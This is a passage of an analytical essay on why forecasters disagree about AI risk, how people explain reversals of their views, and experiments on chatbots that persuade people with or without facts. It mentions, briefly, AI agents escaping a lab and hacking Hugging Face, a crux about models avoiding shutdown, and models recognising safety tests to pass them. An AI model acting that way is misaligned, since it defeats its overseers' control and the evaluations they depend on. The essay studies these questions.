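The crux expected to reduce disagreement the most was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". For the median pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

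Most of that would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR doesn't find these abilities. If it does, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%, leaving them further apart in percentage points than before. The median sceptic would react more strongly than this one, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of such a finding.

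Closing only 5% of a gap is partly a matter of arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it seems. Under conservation of expected evidence, someone who starts at 0.1% can expect only a small change in their estimate. If two people both thought that one likely event would settle their dispute, they would probably disagree less already. The institute also didn't ask what people would believe if several cruxes happened together, which might change their views much more.

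For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned participants' median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, halved their estimates. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if the tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. But seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the researchers' views would make no difference to their own, which made that question the most likely to widen the gap between the groups.

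Rosenberg and colleagues think people were probably treating their peers' changes of mind as a sign that surprising evidence had turned up, rather than planning to conform. That is sensible if the peers examine the evidence for themselves. But if they are all waiting for one another, the whole group could ignore good evidence for years and then change their minds together on very little evidence.

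Learning the same fact doesn't guarantee agreement either. Participants considered how their worry about AI would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control it.

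### Why did the disagreement last?

The two groups agreed on more than is apparent from their headline forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, would occur within the next thousand years. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The groups differed most over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

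The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans spread. Both comparisons are reasonable, and neither group could show that the other was using the wrong one.

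People with different priors, meaning their credences before seeing any evidence, can keep disagreeing even if they reason perfectly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that rational Bayesians with the same priors cannot knowingly disagree. Since the participants knew one another's estimates and still disagreed, they must have had different priors, reasoned imperfectly, or doubted that the others reasoned well. Different priors would themselves need explaining, because some come from experience and others from the company people keep.

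The concerned participants also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One reader of the summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects too. If it trusts them only about AI, it could be special pleading. Another reader thought the concerned side needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with history. That may be true, but a third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Sceptics should be just as wary of a long theoretical argument that advanced AI will stay under control.

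Karger and colleagues favour confirmation bias as an explanation for the lack of movement in the tournament. They think it would be puzzling in ideal Bayesians, but less so in people who look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially about dates too distant for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As evidence, they found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to come later would also make moderate short-term forecasts, and someone who works among worried people would also overestimate how common worry is.

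Motivated reasoning may well have helped keep both sides from changing their minds. One reader of the summary noted that if the concerned participants are right, they are among the most important people in history. The same reader thought the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, but they had built their reputations on methods that work best when the world changes slowly. The direct evidence is stronger for another explanation, that the two sides expected change at different speeds, because this difference appeared in their forecasts.

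### Whose forecasts were better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, including AI results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
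|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but the four results are far from independent, because much of each is explained by language models improving faster than expected. A fair overall ratio would be much closer to the ratio for a single question.

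Despite the specialists' advantage on those questions, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions in the tournament, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

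Accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. The test was weak, since it had only 38 questions and few were about AI. Still, Ruth could not have used forecasters' records in the tournament to decide whether to stay near her friend's view or go back to her brother's. The errors about AI are more relevant to the argument over timing. People who were reassured because they expected slow progress now have less reason to be, though faster progress does not show that the resulting systems will aim to harm anyone or be able to.

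### Have events since then moved anyone?

The METR crux is still open. The AI agents that got loose from OpenAI make a positive answer more plausible, but that answer requires METR or a similar group to conclude that leading models have all three abilities.

Another crux, about AI's skill at forecasting, is now much closer to happening. The concerned group gave it a 33% chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 19%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters still ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the margin could easily be due to chance. Few participants expected to change their estimates of the risk much even if the crux clearly happened. The median concerned participant expected to put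 the risk at 26% if it happened and 21% if it didn't, and the median sceptic at 0.2% or 0.1%. Participants gave even less weight to AI solving new mathematical problems. They expected abilities of this kind to change their estimates much less than signs that AI was escaping control.

The best evidence of movement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'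 from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by more than half in nine months, without any organised debate. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence are now also similar, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Artificial general intelligence is defined here as AI that outdoes nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

Superforecasters seem to have responded to what AI systems did after hardly responding to worried people's arguments. That would fit the sceptics' stated preference for demonstrations over theory. But the panel is a different sample from the 22 people in the 2023 project, and people can expect AI to be important without expecting it to be dangerous. About 70% of the superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts.

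Some of the movement may also be noise. Of the experts and superforecasters, 15% moved up the scale by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate genuine updating from noise. Two answers per person are too few for that, but if the panel kept answering for several years, researchers could test it for excess movement, as Augenblick and Rabin did with geopolitical forecasts.

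The panel's forecasts of catastrophe also depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These two figures are much closer together than those from 2023, though the experts were comparing two possible futures rather than arguing with opponents.

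### A dispute that an experiment could settle

Adversarial collaboration has worked better on a narrower question. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two groups of psychologists. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The two groups disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that minority is also a minority where they live.

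Large language models extracted the competing claims from the two sides' papers, organised the disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers refined these proposals into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the viewers' communities. They registered their plans in advance. The error was indeed greater when the group was a minority both among the faces and in the viewers' community. When the two sides saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

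The AI system may have helped by making the process easier and seem fairer, but Mellers and colleagues didn't compare it with a collaboration that used no AI, so their study can't show that it did. An experiment that could prove either side wrong probably mattered more. Even among scientists, such agreement is far from guaranteed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in these projects. About 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

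No experiment can show within a few months whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The METR question is a partial substitute, since the participants wrote down in 2023 how each answer would change their estimates. By the end of 2030, the institute can ask them again and see whether sceptics and concerned participants changed their estimates as they said they would.

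## What do people who reversed their view of AI risk say moved them, and can they know?

A reversal is a large change in someone's view of AI risk, in either direction. People who reverse their views often explain why in public, and readers can compare the explanation with the person's earlier writing. This is useful because experiments have found that people are often mistaken about what changed their minds, and even about what they used to think.

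### Which premises changed?

The most famous reversals are still those of Hinton and Bengio, who became alarmed in 2023, but less famous people have since described theirs in more detail. In *The Education of a Doomer*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern. He says he used to see alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as ordinary engineering, and assumed that people would insist on staying in control. He now thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is making models harder to understand and worse behaved. He also expects people to hand over control willingly, because AI will do a better job than they can.

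Daniel Selsam, who works at OpenAI, had expected language models to become a useful but limited technology, as earlier kinds of AI did once people understood them. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he says he no longer thinks that language models' weaknesses, such as needing vast amounts of data, do much to limit the danger. Wright (2026) reports in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* that Selsam released the statement on 14 September 2026.

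*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who already worked for an AI safety organisation and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 15%, but did not really believe that an AI would try to escape. The writer's view changed after agents that got loose from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds.

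The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Early in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. He reversed his view on one premise of the case for AI risk. He already took the danger seriously, and in June 2025 he called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 a plausible outcome.

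Two other people became less worried. Richard Smith, a professor writing a book about AI and human extinction, had thought that nobody would ever solve alignment. By March 2026, Smith thought that alignment might be possible and that new technology spreads slowly enough to leave some time (Smith, 2026, *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*). The Deep Dish blogger had announced that he was no longer an "AI doomer", then moved part of the way back when readers replied. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he still maintains that language models won't lead to general intelligence and, following the physicist David Deutsch, that a truly general AI would be open to reasoned argument. But he now accepts that such an AI might be far more dangerous than any human simply because it would think so much faster.

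| Account | What the person credits | Said beforehand what would move them? | Size of the change | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borretti, towards alarm | Worse-behaved models, and many small signs that people defer to AI | Not stated | No numbers | Growing cynicism; dismay at what AI had done to programming |
| Selsam, towards alarm | Rogue agents, and models that notice when they are being tested | Not stated | No numbers; date of change unknown | Other insiders' warnings that week |
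| *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, towards alarm | The Hugging Face incident | Only from memory | From 5–15% to an unstated figure | Not stated |
| Patel, towards earlier dates | AI's progress in mathematics, and faster AI research | Yes, but he named other milestones | From most of a decade to 2030 at the latest | Three months of debates |
| Smith, towards reassurance | Reading sceptics and alignment researchers | Not stated | No numbers | A vow to be less gloomy |
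| Deep Dish, towards reassurance, then partly back | Readers' objections and a podcast discussion | Partly | "Slightly" back | Hundreds of replies |

None of these accounts can show how the person would have responded to weaker reasons, or what their friends said to them in private.

### Had they said what would change their minds?

Only Patel had published dated milestones. Patel (2025) gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. His example of the second was an AI video editor that understood his preferences after six months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) later called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build general AI.

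Eleven months later, Patel believed something close to that. He had decided that AI could automate AI research without first learning as humans do, although the obstacle was still there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't work as his video editor.

Patel could consider evidence outside his own test, because its milestones were forecasts of what AI would be able to do and when, and he never promised to disregard everything else. His December argument implied that a system with such poor learning abilities would struggle to make hard discoveries, so he had good reason to doubt it when one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The step from mathematics to AI research is harder to check. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very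 little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies mostly want whatever improves their measurements. An outsider can confirm that the problem was solved, but would need to know a lot about AI research to judge Patel's reply.

The same evidence should also weaken the argument in Deep Dish somewhat, since it cited "the Dwarkesh question" as support. Patel had asked why language models that know so much hadn't connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. The blogger thought this must puzzle people who expect great things of AI, but not followers of Deutsch. Patel now considers the question answered, at least for mathematics. If the lack of discoveries was a reason to worry less, these discoveries must give some reason to worry more. That reason need not be strong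 for the blogger, who had always expected AI to excel in fields where answers are easy to verify.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* also contains something like a failed prediction. Its writer had helped make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and remembers scoffing at the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. When something very similar happened, the writer had good reason to change their mind.

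Selsam instead says that passed safety tests would not change his mind, because he expects future models to recognise the tests and behave well in them whether or not they are safe. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes 98% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 for danger, so it should hardly reassure anyone, and a hundred passes add little if the model recognises the test every time. Discounting passes in this way is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because a failure would be improbable but extremely informative. But it leaves Selsam with few observations that could reassure him, so if he became alarmed for poor reasons, he would have trouble finding out.

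### Are the changes in proportion to the evidence?

The safety employee still thinks society will more likely than not avoid losing control, so their credence in loss of control is below 50%. Going from 10% to 40%, for example, would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The incident might be that strong as evidence for someone who had thought escapes were absurd. It would be weaker if agents that cheat and escape are also common in worlds where people eventually bring them under control. The employee had also found the arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, and credits the "vividness" of the incident with removing an emotional buffer. That resembles the predictable updating Carlsmith described, and some of the change was probably overdue.

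Borretti says many tiny pieces of evidence changed his mind. He read a paper, written by a language model, that argued against using language models in mathematics, and he noticed people settling arguments online with screenshots of ChatGPT. These observations are far from independent, since cheap, fluent chatbots would lead to all of them. They would also be common in a world where people let AI write their blog posts but kept control of armies and governments, so they only weakly support his claim about permanent loss of control. His remarks about worse-behaved models are more directly relevant to it.

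Patel has stronger evidence for a narrower claim. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic's report that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Both are about AI research itself, so neither depends on the comparison with mathematics. But if he had moved from 20% to 60% on superintelligence by 2030, he too would need a likelihood ratio of 6, and research can speed up a great deal without producing superintelligence within four years.

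Some of Smith's reasons are weak. He was encouraged by a story about an AI that couldn't retain a number for a guessing game, and by running a small model on his own computer. But he claims to be only somewhat more optimistic, and he still wants a pause. He doesn't say how far he has moved from the 12.8% chance of extinction by 2070 that a risk analyst calculated for the book.

### What else was going on?

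Smith is unusually open about having felt hopeful before he had reasons to be. He was depressed in December and vowed before Christmas to lighten up for the sake of his family and friends. By the middle of February he felt hopeful but couldn't say why. He found his reasons a month later, in a week of reading, and admits that "choose to find" may be the right description of how he came to see promise in some of them. Someone who goes looking for hope is selecting evidence, as an advocate does when searching 20 laboratories for a quiet one.

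His new view isn't necessarily worse. Most of what he read that week had come out the year before, and he says he should have known about it. He had nearly finished a book on extinction without reading *AI as Normal Technology* in detail, so his earlier pessimism also came from selective reading, which his good mood may have led him to correct.

The people around them and recent events could have influenced the others. Selsam released his statement six days after Coxon's resignation and just after Amodei had called for a slowdown. On the same day, according to Wright, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind and warned that AI could kill everyone. These events may explain why Selsam spoke up when he did, but he doesn't say when he became worried. Patel thanks three people for working on his essay with him, including Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Borretti also felt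 that AI had spoiled a profession he loved, and he complains that programmers who used to discuss compilers and logic now talk about prompts.

The blogger at Deep Dish, who gave up part of a position he had taken publicly, gives the best evidence that particular reasons made a difference. On a podcast, one host argued that a fast-thinking AI would differ little from a human with a computer, because it would still have to wait for slow physical experiments. Another agreed about the experiments but thought speed would still matter a lot, because people do most of their creative thinking in their own heads. The blogger sided with the second host and became more worried, adding that an AI that knew every book could think productively for a long time before it needed an experiment. He rejected another objection, that more reinforcement learning would produce general intelligence. One would expect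 a discerning person to accept some objections and reject others, but an observer would also need to know whether the blogger accepted the better ones.

### Do people know what moved them?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, which led them to dislike his accent and appearance too. Many believed instead that his accent and appearance had made them dislike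 him.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their judgements by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. In a related study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, students read about a woman applying for a job and said how various facts had affected their opinion of her. Other people, told only what kinds of fact were involved, guessed their effects. The students' reports closely matched these guesses, and both were mostly wrong. Both were accurate, though, about what made her seem intelligent, probably because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence.

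This suggests that published reversals could be tested by asking people who had never read Borretti or Selsam to guess why a programmer or an OpenAI researcher became alarmed in 2026. If they guessed the reasons the essays give, rogue agents and reinforcement learning, the essays would add little evidence about what moved their writers. Smith's essay would add more, since few people would guess that an author became hopeful first and found his reasons afterwards.

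Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues found that people will even explain opinions they do not hold. Before the 2010 Swedish election, 162 voters filled in a survey on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The researchers secretly switched some answers so that each voter's form leaned towards the other side, then asked the voters to explain the switched answers. Voters noticed no more than 22% of the switches, and 92% accepted the overall result as their own. Hall and colleagues call this choice blindness. By their count, up to 48% of the voters were then willing to consider changing coalitions.

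It is understandable to accept a form that seems to be in your own handwriting, and some voters may have been too polite to object. A later study by Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others makes politeness a less likely explanation. The effects on people's attitudes persisted a week later and were considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the switched answers. Writing an essay about a change of mind might strengthen the new view in the same way, whatever caused the change.

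### When does introspection do better?

Critics replied that these experiments make people look worse at explaining their own judgments than they are. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson often compared groups who had seen different things. Someone who has seen only the cold teacher cannot know how they would have reacted to the warm one. People face the same difficulty when they try to say what they would believe if they had never met a certain friend.

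How accurately people report their own thinking also depends on when and how they are asked. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while working on a problem, but less accurately when asked afterwards why they did something. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated a choice blindness experiment with photographs of faces. When an interviewer guided participants through describing in detail how they had chosen, they noticed 80% of the switched photographs, compared with about 20% in the original experiment. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between options with several features can often report quite accurately how much weight they gave to each feature.

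Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be right about what influenced them when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. The Hugging Face incident was both, so the safety employee is probably right that it had an effect. A friend's tone of voice is a less obvious cause, and people may be reluctant to admit that it mattered. So someone's claim that an incident moved them is more credible than a claim that nothing else did.

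### Do people remember their former opinions?

George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students in 1973 about busing children between districts to integrate schools. Some of the students later discussed the subject in small groups, each including a student who secretly worked for the researchers and had prepared good arguments for the other side. Many changed their views. The students then tried to recall their original answers, knowing that the researchers would check. Those who had not been in such a discussion remembered their answers well, but those who had been persuaded remembered their original opinion as close to their new one. The persuaded students thought the discussion had informed them or confirmed what they already believed.

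Ruth might likewise come to believe that she was always somewhere around 30%. People who announce a reversal are less likely to overlook it, but they can overestimate how much they changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had taken a study skills course that did them little good. Afterwards the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which let them believe they had improved. Someone who thinks of themselves as a convert could similarly exaggerate how complacent, or how frightened, they used to be.

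Borretti's recollections show why dated records help. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that AI had made the future he dreamt of as a teenager feel exciting and within reach. Two days later, Borretti (2026) wrote that he had never cared about AI, except as a quicker way to technologies that would improve humans. He may have meant that he was excited about what AI could bring rather than about AI itself, but a reader who saw only one of the posts would get a different idea of where he started depending on which one it was. Patel's 2025 essays establish his starting point much more clearly. Smith remembers ranting about the end of days at his brother's sixtieth birthday and driving a couple away to the buffet, so there were witnesses to what he believed then.

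### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Suppose Ruth learned for certain that she would still be at 5% if her friend had moved abroad years ago. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was in a similar position. He had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those true because of how the world is. He realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, where its most famous critic taught. But he still found his reasons for accepting it convincing when he went over them.

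Roger White argues in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) that such discoveries usually give less reason for doubt than they seem to. All beliefs have causes, and a strange cause does not by itself make a belief doubtful. The cause matters if it reveals something else, for instance that the person never had good reasons or that equally capable people disagree. Ruth knew that people disagree about AI long before she imagined her friend abroad, so she learns little from imagining it.

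In "Irrelevant Influences" (2018), Katia Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief itself, to think they are mistaken. Someone who learns that a pill has given them random beliefs about Napoleon has such a reason, but someone who learns that their friends influenced their view of AI has one only if there is separate evidence that those friends tend to lead people astray. Miriam Schoenfield has suggested that the same evidence can sometimes reasonably support more than one view, and a person's background may then just explain which one they hold. But even if 5% and 40% were both reasonable, Ruth would still need a reason to go from one to the other.

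When people cannot check the arguments themselves, how strongly their change of mind supports their new view depends on how often their circle would have convinced them even if that view were wrong. Suppose that 80% of people who spend a year among worried researchers become worried if the risk is high, and 70% do even if it is low. If Amir became worried there, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.14, and he should raise his probability that the risk is high from 10% to 11%. If the figures were 60% and 20%, the ratio would be 3, and he should raise it to 25%. To judge which figures are closer to the truth, Amir needs to know how readily members of his circle accept bad arguments for their own side, not just that they influenced him.

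Dylan Matthews is a good test case because he changed both his view and the people he works with. As a journalist in 2015, he went to an effective altruism conference and wrote that speculation about AI might distract the movement from helping the world's poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was wrong to dismiss the subject and now puts much more trust in the people who took it seriously early on. He has also left journalism to work for a funder in the same movement, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The job might have made him trust these people more, or he might have taken it because he already trusted them.

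Readers don't have to settle that, because his main evidence is a forecasting record that they can check. He notes, for example, that Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, while the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Selective memory is a bigger problem. The people he remembers from the conference include a future co-founder of Anthropic and the person who later shaped Claude's personality, and anyone there whose bet on AI failed would be easier to forget. He does mention an earlier group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. A person whose circle finds AI risk silly should check that circle's record just as carefully, including forecasts like Pinker's about arithmetic.

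## Do chatbots change minds with facts or with rhetoric?

People often can't say what changed their minds, but experimenters can remove possible causes one at a time to see which mattered. This is difficult with human speakers, who can't give the same talk a thousand times and leave out the facts in half of them. But a chatbot can have thousands of conversations under whatever instructions researchers write.

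Much of this research builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). More than 2,100 people told a GPT-4 chatbot about a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence they thought supported it, and the chatbot argued against the theory. Belief in it fell by about 20% on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that belief fell about 16.5 points more, on a 100-point scale, than it did among people who talked to the model about something else. The effect had hardly faded two months later.

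Many psychologists had assumed that conspiracy theories meet needs other than accuracy, so evidence would do little to change believers' minds. The chatbot may have succeeded by giving believers better evidence than they usually hear. But people might also have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, warmed to a chatbot that seemed patient and friendly, or given in to its long, fluent replies. If that is why they changed their minds, the change was much less reasoned.

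### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,290 people each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model condensed the theory into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who answered 50 or higher, and their average was 82. They then talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and rated the statement again. The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, compared the full dialogue with a single message and with a chat about an unrelated subject.

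| What participants got | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue, with reasons and evidence against the theory | 333 | 10.9 |
| Chatbot with instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to be as brief as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| Advance notice that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
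| The same exchange, presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the person's belief | 364 | 11.8 |
| Chat about something unrelated | 203 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the chatbot without facts was clearly less effective than the standard one. It still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of its first messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

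The chatbot that only had to inform people was much less friendly than the standard one, but it used nearly as much evidence and was about as effective. Two further versions of the experiment, with 301 people in total, measured belief differently to check whether the fall in belief came from how the researchers asked the question. Neither change made a clear difference.

A single message had about 79% of the effect of the full dialogue, after subtracting the small change among people who had talked about something unrelated. A large effect therefore does not require a long, friendly conversation, though one may add something.

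The experiments could have missed fairly large differences. The first could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the effect of the standard dialogue. If telling people about the chatbot's aim had cut its effect by a third, the experiment would probably have missed it. Warnings may matter, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave some protection. The second experiment could reliably detect differences of about 4.6 points or more, and the single message may have kept anywhere from 58% to all of the dialogue's effect.

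### Was it really the facts?

The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and reasoned replies to what the person had said. Costello, Pennycook and Rand accept that their result reflects the combined effect of removing them all. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, raise a further problem with studies of this type, which is that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally.

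When the researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, most mentioned facts, evidence or logic that addressed their own claims. Their answers add little evidence, because anyone guessing why a person gave up a conspiracy theory would probably say the same. The random assignment is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on participants knowing why their beliefs changed.

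People who care more about evidence may also have responded to it more. In data from the 2024 study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of open-mindedness averaged an extra 3.7 points of belief change. However, they took the test about 12 days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

Across three experiments, each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. People with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points, so deference to AI may explain part of the effect but can't explain most of it.

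*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) uses transcripts from the 2024 study to examine people who resisted the chatbot. Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in their theories, and some of them treated the chatbot as a gullible person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another refused to keep talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

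Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers may be crediting the arguments with effects that depend on what people think the chatbot is. They also noticed that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that includes asking open questions and reflecting back what the person says. The single paragraph of instructions behind its 1.4 million words had not told it to do so. The transcripts can't show whether these techniques changed anyone's mind, and the later experiment suggests that friendliness was not essential. But the average fall in belief can hide people who came away angry or more convinced than before. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found signs of a similar divide among 336 people who talked to chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates seemed easier to convince, and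 people with extreme views sometimes became more entrenched.

Participants who resisted the chatbot may have been reasonable. One participant objected that it trusted government sources too readily. If someone thinks officials would deny a plot whether or not it existed, an official denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change their belief. Whether they are reasoning well depends on whether their distrust is justified, which the transcript and final rating don't show.

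### Do more facts persuade more?

If facts change minds, more facts might change them more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies.

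Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner encourages people to talk about their own experiences, both did worse than having no particular strategy. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Conditions in which the models made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

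Elections are a harder test because voters usually know a lot about the candidates already. In a study published in Nature in 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Scientific American reports that the chatbots moved people by a couple of points out of 100. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points the other way. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers also tried making the chatbots argue without facts. This made them much less persuasive, as in the conspiracy experiments.

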